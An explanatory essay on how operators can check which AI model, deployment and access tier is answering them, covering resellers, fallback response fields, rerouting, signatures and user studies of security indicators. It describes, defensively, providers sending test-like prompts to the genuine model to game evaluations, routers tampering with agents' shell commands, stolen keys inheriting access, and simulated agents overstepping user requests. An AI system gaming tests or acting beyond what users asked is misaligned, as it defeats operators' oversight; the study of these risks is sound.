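# Verifying which AI model, deployment and permission level an operator is using

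## What an operator needs to know about an AI session

Large language models such as GPT-6 and Claude run in data centres, and nearly everyone who uses one reaches it over a network, through a chat app, a coding tool or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The person or organisation directing such a session is its operator. Operators cannot see the machine that answers them, but they have session indicators, which are labels, notices or response fields that name the model, the deployment or the permission level. The company at the other end of the connection usually writes these indicators.

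A deployment is a model plus the software that serves it, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), the safeguards, the tools and the environment. The permission level consists of the account's access tier and the session permissions. The access tier determines which models the account may use and how strict the safeguards are. Session permissions determine what a running session may read, change or execute. Authenticating a session means checking its deployment and permission level by some means other than reading its label.

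### An analyst, a coding tool and a reseller

A hypothetical security analyst at a mid-sized company, working under OpenAI's actual rules as of late 2026, has a report of a flaw in her company's own web service. She wants an AI agent, a model that works in a loop and acts through tools, to reproduce the flaw on a test copy and write a patch. OpenAI has approved her company for Daybreak Blue, the lower of two access tiers in its programme for security teams, under which some models decline fewer requests that look like hacking. But somebody in purchasing set up her coding tool to connect to a reseller instead of OpenAI. The reseller offers many providers' models at one address and on one bill. The tool's status line reads "GPT-6 Sol".

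She may be wrong about which model she is using. According to Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the client addresses a model by name and receives text, and nothing in the exchange proves that the named model produced it. If a smaller model answers, fails to reproduce the flaw and reports that the code looks sound, she closes the ticket and the flaw remains. This is worse than a crash, because a confident negative result gives her no reason to look again. The model can also change without anyone acting in bad faith. Early in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors passed suspicious-looking requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, and only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice at the time.

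An operator may have the right model in a deployment she does not expect. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained for weeks that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. A bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour. A new line in the system prompt, meant to shorten answers, lowered the score on one evaluation by about 3%. The API was unaffected. An analyst affected by the bug has an agent that no longer has its reasons for ruling out a piece of code, and she will probably blame the model or her own instructions. What happens to her data also depends on the deployment. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention,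 so her description of an unpatched flaw may be stored when she thinks it is not.

The reseller does the most damage to her beliefs about her access tier. Approval for Daybreak Blue, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, covers only the authorised person or service, the workspace or API project, the model and the product surface. A request that arrives under the reseller's credentials comes from the reseller's project, so her company's approval does not reach it. Nor may the reseller lend her an approval of its own, since OpenAI forbids resale and proxying of Daybreak to third-party customers. (Other providers arrange this differently: Anthropic has a route by which users of third-party platforms link their account and apply through the platform.)

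Even a direct connection would not show her which safeguards apply. The Daybreak controls are off by default, and an organisation owner has to enable them for the project. Their effect also depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, so she could lose the tier's benefit by upgrading and not realise it. She would notice a refusal, but a refusal is poor evidence of which safeguards apply. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* lists an eligibility or setup mismatch, stale credentials, an incorrect model mapping and a policy boundary among the possible causes, and checking them can take days. She could also wrongly believe that standard safeguards apply, give the project's key to an automated job and rely on the model to refuse requests that it will in fact carry out.

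Last, she may be wrong about which systems the agent can access. Trusted Access is reserved for authorised defensive work, but it does not confine the agent to authorised systems. OpenAI says it "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". A coding agent runs its commands on the developer's machine and, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out, with the developer's authority. If her terminal can reach the production database, so can the agent. This is the only one of the four mistakes that she may be unable to undo, because an exploit run against the live service will already have taken effect by the time she finds out.

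### Two directions of authentication

The system should prove to the operator which model she is using, in which deployment and with which permissions. The operator should also prove her identity to the system, so that the provider knows whom it is granting a less restricted tier.

Providers have built much more of the second kind of proof. For Daybreak, OpenAI requires the company to complete a "Know Your Business" check with Persona, an identity-verification firm, and then reviews its eligibility internally. Organisations with the higher tier, Daybreak Red, must enforce single sign-on, and the most capable cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, by default accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. In return, the analyst receives a model name. When access goes through a reseller, the reseller controls both that name and the invoice. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues,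 2026) gives this as the reason that reading either one is not enough.

Authentication in one direction does not provide it in the other. OpenAI could know the analyst's employer, office network and sign-in history while she has no proof of what is answering her. Conversely, a system could prove its identity to a stranger, as websites do. Her reseller prevents authentication in both directions, because it logs in to the provider as itself and she logs in to the reseller. She and the provider have each authenticated only the reseller.

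### Four sources of error

A label can mislead even when the provider is honest. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that, from 5 August 2025, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. The bug affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the degradation that users were reporting. The name "Sonnet 4" was still accurate, but a provider cannot use a label to disclose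 a fault it does not know about.

A provider may also substitute models on purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes cost as the usual motive. For example, a provider may sell a model with 405 billion parameters but serve one with 70 billion, or serve a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. A provider may also send requests to a variant when the servers for the named model are full. Cai and colleagues allow that this can be well-intentioned, but it may still invalidate the results of a researcher who relied on the named model's abilities. A dishonest provider can look for questions that resemble a test, send those to the genuine model, and send everything else to the cheaper one.

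An intermediary may be dishonest even if the provider is honest. A reseller, router or gateway can read the whole exchange, and according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. This is a particular risk for a coding agent, because the response may contain a shell command that the agent then runs. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found routers in actual use that could manipulate such commands or steal secrets. By contrast, Wu and colleagues bought access from 20 resellers and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 screened responses to harmless coding requests. However, four of the resellers returned tool calls (instructions to the agent to run a tool) after the request had switched tools off, and five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more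 input tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) than the official API did for identical requests. The tool calls did not recur when the team tested again 11 to 18 days later. Wu and colleagues decline to call any of this malicious, and I think they are right to present that as a limit of their method. A reseller may legitimately convert formats, cache answers or add a disclosed wrapper, and when several intermediaries handle a request, the client cannot tell which one caused a problem.

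An attacker with stolen credentials can deceive the provider about who is using the model, even if every label the attacker sees is accurate. An API key is a long secret string, and whoever holds it can act as the account. Daybreak access through a key depends on the project the key belongs to, so a thief who copied the analyst's key would presumably inherit her tier, unless another control such as an address list stopped him. Even honest intermediaries increase the risk of theft. Wu and colleagues point to a vulnerability in LiteLLM, a piece of relay software, that could expose the credentials it manages. The analyst could also lose her own access, because OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation's access to its cyber models if suspicious traffic crosses a threshold, unless the organisation has attached a separate identifier to each user's requests.

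### Hashes, signatures, nonces and TLS

Most of the technical remedies combine a few cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the string begins 185f8db3 and the rest changes too. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the analyst has a file's hash, she can check whether a copy is exact by hashing the copy and comparing the results. This works as well for the hundreds of gigabytes in a large model as for one word. A match shows only that the copy is the same as the file originally hashed, so she still needs a trustworthy source for the original hash.

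A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. This example uses RSA, a standard scheme, with very small numbers. The provider publishes the numbers 3 and 33 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the statement "this is GPT-6 Sol", whose hash we assume is 4, it raises 4 to the 7th power (16,384), divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The analyst raises 16 to the 3rd power (4,096), divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If the reseller alters the statement and its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches. To make a new one, the reseller would need the secret 7, which it could work out by factoring 33 into 3 times 11. Real keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can factor in any useful time. The analyst must also get the public numbers from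 somewhere other than the reseller, which could otherwise give her its own.

A valid signature can be old. The reseller might save Monday's signed statement and show it again on Friday, when another model is answering. The analyst can prevent this with a nonce, a random number that she picks fresh for each check. She sends, say, 739,114 and asks for a signed statement that includes it. Monday's statement contains a different number, so it fails. (A real nonce is far longer, so that nobody can guess it or collect signed statements in advance.) But a reseller could still forward her number to the genuine model, collect a fresh signed statement and attach it to an answer from somewhere else. The nonce proves only that the statement is recent, so the signature has to cover the answer too.

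Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, combines these tools. The server presents a certificate, which is a statement linking its name to a public key, signed by an organisation the browser already trusts. The server then proves that it holds the matching secret key by signing a hash of the opening messages, which include a fresh random value from the browser. From then on, the browser and server encrypt what they send, and an outsider on the network cannot read it or alter it unnoticed.

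TLS identifies the server at the other end of the analyst's connection, which in her case is the reseller's. Her encrypted connection ends there, and the reseller opens another one to the provider, so the reseller can read the full exchange even if both connections work perfectly. If she had connected directly to OpenAI, TLS would have proved that the server was OpenAI's, but nothing about the model behind it.

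### A claim, a signed claim and evidence

The status line in the analyst's tool is an unverified claim. Anyone on the path between the model and the tool could have written it, and she cannot find out who did.

A signature identifies who made a claim, but the claim may still be false. If OpenAI signed the words "GPT-6 Sol" together with the operator's nonce and a hash of the answer, the reseller could not change any of them without detection, and OpenAI could not easily deny them later. Wu and colleagues add that the protection from signed responses depends on which objects the signature covers and which issuers the client trusts. A signature over the model's name does not verify the system prompt, the safeguards or the access tier.

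Independently checkable evidence is evidence that the analyst, or an auditor acting for her, can test without taking the provider's word for the claim in question. She might compare the answers with those of a reference copy she trusts, or ask for attestation, in which the hardware signs a record of the software a machine started with. The effect of each grade of assurance depends on the source of error.

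| Source of error | Claim | Claim signed by the provider | Independently checkable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fault | Repeats the mistake | Repeats the mistake under a valid signature | Can expose it, if the evidence covers the part that failed |
| Provider that substitutes | False | False, with a named author | Can expose it, if the provider cannot single out the test |
| Dishonest intermediary | Open to rewriting on the way | Rewriting becomes detectable, if the signature covers the answer | Can expose it, if the evidence belongs to the answer received |
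| Stolen credentials | May be accurate, and does not help | May be accurate, and does not help | Does not help; the provider has to check the person |

No check is fully independent. Comparing answers with those of a reference copy requires the analyst to trust that the copy is genuine, and attestation requires her to trust the chip's maker. But she can rely on a party with less to gain from misleading her than a reseller whose margin grows when it serves something cheaper.

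## How a session shows which model answered

A program that calls a model over an API sends a request with a "model" field, which the operator or her software has filled in with a name such as "claude-fable-5". The provider's server uses that name to select which model to run, then returns a response with its own model field. The app or coding tool displays a label that it takes either from its own settings, which give the model the operator requested, or from the response, which gives the model the server reported. The analyst's status line, "GPT-6 Sol", could come from either, and she would have to read the tool's documentation or code to find out which.

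The model names in a request and its response often differ for a harmless reason. The request may use a short name for the current version of a model, and the response then gives the full version, sometimes with a date. But a difference can also mean that another model answered. Some apps show a notice when this happens, but only if their developers have programmed them to look for signs of a switch. Without a notice, the operator can still check a log. Her own tool may keep one on her machine, and OpenAI also shows the responding model in its API request logs.

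### Menu entries that cover several models

In March 2026, OpenAI cut the model menu for ChatGPT Plus subscribers to three entries: Instant, Thinking and Pro. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT n'utilise pas une seule IA*, subscribers who choose one of these are requesting a style of working, and ChatGPT more often decides which model runs. The decision depends on the complexity of the prompt and other factors, and reaching a usage limit can also cause a switch. Two people who pick the same entry at the same moment may therefore get different models. OpenAI does this because its most powerful models are slow and expensive to run. Subscribers can still find older models in the settings, where they can also turn off automatic switching.

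The label "Thinking" is accurate, but it does not identify a model. Someone planning a holiday doesn't need to know which model they are using, but a researcher who has to repeat an experiment does, as does an analyst who must record which model reviewed a piece of code.

A router can also override the user's choice of model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* covers an earlier dispute in which paying users complained that ChatGPT moved their conversations to a more conservative model when the topic became emotionally or legally sensitive. Many had wanted to stay with a specific model, such as GPT-4o, and could no longer tell from their selection which model was answering.

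In November 2026, Google removed the model's name from the header of AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. The header had shown which Gemini model the user had selected, and now it reads only "AI Mode". Search Engine Roundtable (2026) quotes Rajan Patel, Google's vice-president of engineering for Search, who called the change "intended" and added that Google was thinking about how to bring an indicator back. The name disappeared just as the available models were changing. In the same days, Google extended Gemini 4 Carbon from its most expensive subscription to the next one down and gave all users Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Even the old header would not have been good evidence of which model answered, because it showed only the user's selection.

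### Anthropic's fallback response, field by field

Anthropic's API returns a much fuller record. Several recent Anthropic models run with classifiers, which are separate automated checks for dangerous or prohibited requests. One of these models is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as the safeguarded public version of a more restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request, the API returns an ordinary response with HTTP status 200, the code for success. The response's stop_reason field is "refusal", and another field gives the category: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, or a general category for everything else.

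On the API, a blocked request ends unless the developer has asked for fallback. The developer can list up to three substitute models, which the API tries in order, or enter "default" to let Anthropic choose one according to the category. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model, so a developer who uses it learns the substitute's name only from the response. For Fable 5, however, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only two permitted substitutes, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Only a classifier's block triggers the fallback. If Fable 5's servers are overloaded, the API returns an error instead of quietly passing the request to a cheaper model, a kind of substitution that Cai and colleagues describe.

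Suppose the analyst uses Anthropic's API directly to ask Fable 5 to reproduce the flaw in her web service, and names Opus 4.8 as the substitute. A classifier flags the request as cyber harm before Fable 5 has written anything, and Opus 4.8 answers. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample response for this situation, and three parts of it identify the model.

The first is the top-level model field, which contains "claude-opus-4-8", the model that produced the returned message, although the request contained "claude-fable-5". A tool that labels the answer with the name from the request instead of this field will show the wrong model.

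The second is the fallback block. A response from this API is a list of content blocks, mostly text, and a block of the type "fallback" marks each place where one model's output ends and another's begins. Its "from" entry holds the name of the model that the classifier blocked, exactly as the developer typed it, and "to" holds the full identifier of the model that continued. A third entry, "trigger", gives the reason, here a refusal in the category "cyber". Anthropic added the trigger recently. Its *Refusals and fallback* had only "from" and "to" in June 2026, so a developer could see that a switch had happened but not which policy had caused it.

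The third part, usage.iterations, lists each attempt. In the sample, the first entry has the type "message", the model Fable 5 and no output tokens. The second has the type "fallback_message", the model Opus 4.8 and 264 output tokens. Anthropic also uses this list as its billing record, and charges for every attempt that produced output at the rates of the model that ran it. It charges for attempts that a classifier blocked before any output only in some categories, which don't include cyber harm, so here the analyst pays only for Opus 4.8's answer. The link to billing makes the list somewhat more credible than a label alone, because a false entry for the answer would also mean a false charge, and a customer can compare the list with her invoice.

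In its own apps, Anthropic turns model switching on by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app shows a notice that the model has changed and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The model picker then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 work the same way, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Users of any of these models can choose to pause the conversation instead of switching.

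The user may not understand why a switch happened, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. If an analyst's agent opens a folder of old exploit code, the session could switch away from Fable 5 even though the analyst never mentioned hacking. An attacker who can plant such text where an agent will read it could presumably trigger a switch to a weaker model.

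### Where a careless reader goes wrong

These fields do not always appear together. For a request to Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the substitute, Anthropic's current documentation gives the following signs:

| What happened | Model name at the start of a stream | Fallback block | usage.iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered | Fable 5 | None | No fallback_message entry |
| A classifier blocked Fable 5 before any output | Opus 4.8 | First in the content | Fable 5 as message, Opus 4.8 as fallback_message |
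| A classifier blocked Fable 5 partway through | Fable 5 | At the point of the switch | Fable 5 as message, Opus 4.8 as fallback_message |
| The API sent a later turn straight to Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | None | Opus 4.8 only, as fallback_message |

A tool that reads the model's name only at the start of a response can mislabel the response in the third row. Most chat apps and coding tools stream their answers, so the server sends the text in small pieces as the model produces it. The first event in the stream, message_start, contains the model's name. If a classifier blocks Fable 5 after three paragraphs, the server has already sent that event with Fable 5's name, and Opus 4.8 continues on the same stream. The tool will still show "Fable 5" at the end unless it also looks for the fallback block or reads the usage record that arrives with the last events.

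In this case, two models wrote the finished answer, so naming only one would be inaccurate. Opus 4.8 receives the text that Fable 5 had written so far, but no other kinds of block, such as those containing Fable 5's reasoning. If the answer analyzes the analyst's flaw, its second half comes from a weaker model that has the first half's conclusions but not the reasoning behind them.

If Fable 5 is blocked after it has started writing, and the developer has not asked for streaming, the API handles the block differently by dropping the partial answer and having Opus 4.8 answer without seeing it. The response then looks the same as one in which Fable 5 never started, except that the first entry of `usage.iterations` shows the output tokens Fable 5 produced.

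The fourth row comes from what Anthropic calls sticky routing. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends later turns directly to the model that answered. This avoids an attempt that the classifiers would probably block again. These later turns contain no fallback block, because no classifier blocked them and there was no handover to mark. Suppose a classifier blocks the third turn of a ten-turn conversation and the rest follows within the hour. Opus 4.8 may then answer eight of the ten turns, while a program that counts fallback blocks finds one. The developer also can't assume that every turn after the first block came from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort and the API may try Fable 5 again at any time.

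In June 2026, sticky routing applied only to requests without streaming, so a tool that streamed its answers did not have to allow for it. It now applies to streaming requests too, so a stream detector that was correct in June may undercount if it has not been updated since.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) recommends usage.iterations as the one reliable check for each turn. Checking for a fallback block is less reliable because the guide and the current documentation disagree about when one appears. The guide says a retry before the first output is invisible in a stream, but the current documentation says such a retry puts a fallback block at the start of the content. Checking usage.iterations works in either case.

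This check also needs the stop_reason field. If the classifiers block the substitute as well, the API returns the last model's refusal, and usage.iterations still contains a fallback_message entry for it. A program that looks only for that entry would record an answer from Opus 4.8 when there was none. Anthropic's sample code therefore counts a fallback as having served the request only if stop_reason is something other than "refusal". Refusals also return a success code, so companies that monitor their systems by counting errors would miss them.

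A coding agent often starts subagents, which are additional model sessions that each handle part of the job. Fallback settings do not carry over to calls that a tool makes while it runs, so the developer has to configure fallback for each of those calls. In Claude Code, as Bricken and colleagues explain, only the subagent that meets a refusal moves to the weaker model, and the rest of the session stays on Fable 5. During a long task, the analyst could have Fable 5 planning the work and Opus 4.8 examining the most important file, with one status line for both.

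### OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), and treated it as its first model with a high level of cyber capability. As the previous section mentioned, automated monitors sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2 instead, and at first only a test version of the command-line tool showed a notice when this happened. OpenAI promised the same notice in its other clients "in the next few days". Until then, an operator using one of those clients could be working with GPT-5.2 without any notice on the screen.

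One subscriber described this on the forum Hacker News on 12 February, in *Ask HN* (2026). He had used Codex since the morning, and in the afternoon it became much slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logging and found the record of a completed response, whose model field contained "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The server had sent the substitute's correct name, but his client had not displayed it. A later commenter in the thread complained that the rerouting had returned even though he had verified his identity with OpenAI.

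This account comes from a single user, but its central detail is a log line, and OpenAI's own page confirms that such rerouting took place. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes a statement that the company planned to add notifications to all Codex products, which also indicates that the rerouting came before the notices. It is unclear how many people this affected. OpenAI expected it to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and acknowledged that its monitors would sometimes flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The checks applied to accounts at the time, though OpenAI said it wanted to apply most of them to individual requests instead. A developer could therefore have lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary programming because of an earlier request. She could regain access by joining the company's Trusted Access programme.

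On OpenAI's API, by contrast, requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy" once OpenAI has suspended access over suspicious traffic. An error is more disruptive than a substitute model because it stops the operator's program, but she cannot mistake it for an answer from the model she requested. Anthropic made a similar choice, switching models automatically in its apps and refusing by default on its API. Developers can therefore detect the intervention more easily than app users, who depend on the notice to learn that the model has changed.

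### Benchmark scores that mix two models

In June 2026, organisations that test AI models had to decide how to handle answers that Fable 5 had not written. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, compared their methods. Most of these organisations used the API, where they could either let Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions or count each refusal as a failure.

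Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combination of ten tests, allowed fallback and included the substitute's answers in the score. The substitute, Opus 4.8, answered roughly 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, so on those tasks the ranking in effect compared Opus 4.8 with itself. The combined score was 64.9, the highest on the index and 3.5% above Opus 4.8's own.

Vals AI, another testing company, published its results both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures. Its overall index barely differed, at 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback, which ranked second, and 55.56% without, which ranked 94th. If both scores come from the same set of answers, the 37.62-point difference consists of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a classifier had blocked Fable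 5, and these make up about two-fifths of the correct answers in the score with fallback.

The first figure approximates what a customer gets if she configures fallback to Opus 4.8, and the second approximates what she gets if she does not. Neither measures how well Fable 5 answers graduate-level science questions, because the classifiers kept many of those questions from reaching it. Anthropic updated its biology classifier for the Fable models on 6 August 2026, so the share of blocked questions has probably changed since Vals AI ran its test, and both figures may be out of date.

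Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, tried to separate the two models' results. This required searching the logs for tasks that Opus 4.8 had touched, because Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, which recorded a switch in a separate log event and not in the answer. On tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%, and the composite of the two groups was 22.0%. The paper also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, but a composite of 22.0% would imply that Opus 4.8 took over nearer 15%, so the figures may not all cover the same tasks. The tasks that Fable 5 completed alone are the ones the classifiers let through, so its score on them is comparable only with other models' scores on the same subset.

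The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user of the model to accept that their prompts and outputs would be kept for 30 days.

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now records the requested model and the serving model for every answer that fell back, including turns that sticky routing sent straight to the substitute. It also shows the number of fallbacks for each test item. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect by default passes a refusal on for scoring like any other output, and the refusal typically gets a zero that looks the same as a wrong answer. The evaluator has to turn on the fail_on_refusal option to make each refusal an explicit error instead.

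### What an indicator is worth

A developer can read the response fields with a few lines of code. These fields contain the provider's serving software's record of which model it chose. This record is the provider's own statement, and it is useful when the provider changes the model openly, for reasons such as safety or load, and reports the change correctly. The Codex subscriber learned from such a field which model had answered when his screen did not show it.

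The fields cannot reveal a fault that leaves the model's name unchanged, such as the misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests in 2025. A provider could also restrict what the named model will do on some topics without altering any field. And because the provider controls the software that fills in the fields, it can deliberately run a cheaper model and enter the expensive one's name.

An intermediary can do the same from outside. The fields are plain text, so the analyst's reseller could easily replace "claude-opus-4-8" with "claude-fable-5", delete the fallback block and remove the extra entry from usage.iterations. Anthropic's own client library makes a harmless edit of this kind when a developer lets it handle retries, adding fallback blocks to the response on the developer's machine. Even an honest reseller could lose the information, for example by converting the response to another provider's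 format that has no place for a fallback block.

The analyst can therefore usually believe a response that names a weaker model than the one she requested, because a provider or reseller has little to gain from falsely reporting a downgrade. She learns much less from a response that names the model she requested, since an honest provider and a dishonest reseller would both send her that name.

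## Whether people notice and trust these indicators

An accurate indicator helps operators only if they look at it and know what it means. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from web browsers, which have shown signs of a site's identity since the 1990s. The main studies, from 2007 and 2019, did not involve AI, but their participants had the similar task of checking who was at the other end of a connection by looking at a small sign near the edge of the screen.

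### Padlocks, pictures and company names

*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) asked 67 customers of one bank to log in to its website and look up details such as the date of their last statement. Software on the laptop they used made the connection look less safe at each login. First it removed the padlock and the "https" in the address. Then it also removed a picture that each customer had chosen earlier and the bank had told them to look for before typing a password. Finally it replaced the password page with a full-page browser warning that advised against continuing.

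| What the participant saw | Entered the password, all participants | Entered the password, own account |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No picture either | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

Participants who played a doctor doing his banking took significantly more risks than those who used their own accounts. Telling some of them that the doctor worried about security made no measurable difference. Most participants were students, and the three clues always came in the same order, so we can't tell from the study exactly how much better a warning page works than a missing picture. One man who ignored the warning explained that he had then seen the right picture, so a familiar sign of safety had outweighed an explicit warning. A later experiment, *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, varied how accustomed participants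 were to such pictures, how much they earned and how strongly the instructions stressed security. None of this changed how well the pictures worked.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on whether people react when a browser stops showing who owns a website. Some websites had paid for an extended validation certificate, which requires an outside authority to check which legal entity owns the site. Chrome displayed that entity's name beside the address. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the name from 1% of the users of Chrome's main release and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of installations. People submitted forms, filled in card details and left pages at practically the same rates in both groups. They opened the panel behind the indicator less often when the name was missing, on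 0.02% of page loads instead of 0.25%. The sites were genuine, so failing to react did no harm, but a perfect imitation without the certificate would have looked the same to users who had the name hidden.

The same team also showed 1,180 Americans a picture of a Google login page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com. When asked to name the site, 85% said Google. The team tried seven designs for the address bar, most of them meant to draw attention to the real domain, and found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt about logging in. People who felt comfortable mostly explained that the page looked familiar.

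In 2023 Google replaced Chrome's padlock with an icon of sliders. *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) attributes the change to research and to the spread of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. In a 2021 study, only 11% of participants knew precisely what the padlock meant, that outsiders could not read or alter the connection. The Chromium team called the misunderstanding harmful because nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS and so displayed the padlock too. The padlock had also become too common to be very informative. According to TechSpot, over 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used HTTPS by then, whereas in 2013 only 14% of the top million sites did. Google chose the sliders icon partly because it "does not imply 'trustworthy'", according to a list reproduced in Helme's *It's been a really long time coming*.

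A label for a verified model, such as the green one in Brave's browser, could have both problems. Users may think it means the answer is reliable, when it only verifies the system that produced the answer, and they may not notice when the label disappears.

### Prompts and labels in AI tools

No study seems to have tested whether operators notice a model's name, or a message that another model has taken over. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 73% said they matched the model to the difficulty of the task, and 27% said they usually kept the tool's default. A wrong label could therefore affect a choice that most of them make deliberately.

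Research on AI tools has looked more closely at permission prompts, which ask the operator to approve an action before the agent takes it. In the same survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The rate was almost as high, 61%, among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among those who had not, and heavier use of agents did not explain the difference. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines of code, were less likely to skip close review when approving destructive commands or requests to read secret files.

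Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 said they read prompts carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful the respondents are.

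*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how 113 people without a software background supervised 18 agent actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The group that set standing rules let through about 60% of the excessive actions. The published differences imply that the group that approved each action let through about 40%. That group had only 18 prompts to read, so long exposure to prompts can't explain much of its error rate. But the day was simulated, and Schechter and colleagues' results with role-players suggest that people take more care when the risk is their own.

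Even people who notice a label may not change how they act. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot built to agree with them. Two labels that disclosed this tendency or its effects slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, but had limited effect on how far they followed its advice. A plain notice that they were talking to an AI made no detectable difference. An operator could likewise read "answered by a less capable model", believe it, and still use the answer as before.

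### Acting correctly for the wrong mode

A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode a person thinks the system is in but is wrong in its actual mode, such as typing a password with caps lock on. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied a more serious form among airline pilots. Older machines mostly changed mode when somebody operated a switch, but the pilots' flight computers also changed mode by themselves, for instance on reaching a set altitude. Pilots sometimes missed these changes even though the display showed the new mode correctly.

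Investigators considered confusion between two descent modes a likely explanation for the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew used one knob to set either the angle or the speed of descent, depending on the mode. The digits "33" meant a gentle slope of 3.3 degrees in one mode and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute in the other.

The comparison with an AI session works best for permissions. Suppose the analyst types "clear out the old test data" in a session that she believes requires her approval for each command. If the session is set to run commands without approval, the vague instruction is unsafe, and she has made a mode error in the pilots' sense. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had a similar experience when he approved an action and the agent did something he didn't expect, but he had misjudged the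 action, not the mode.

The comparison with flight modes fits a change of model less closely. As with the flight computer, the switch is automatic and the display is correct but easy to miss. However, the analyst's request has roughly the same meaning whichever model receives it, and the difference is in the quality of the work. A pilot in the wrong mode who checks the altitude will soon see it falling too fast, while the analyst may get a fluent and plausible answer from either model. Her likely error is one of omission, such as not rechecking an analysis that a weaker model finished. Pilots also train on a fixed list of documented modes, whereas a provider can add a model or change the routing between sessions.

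### Imitated indicators and the trusted path

An attacker can also fake the indicator. In a picture-in-picture attack, a web page displays an image of a browser window, with its own address bar and padlock, inside the real one. Jackson and colleagues tested this on 27 people in 2007. According to Thompson and colleagues, the company name in the real address bar did not help participants spot the fake, even after training. A genuine indicator can also mislead, as when one researcher obtained a valid certificate for a company he had named "Identity Verified".

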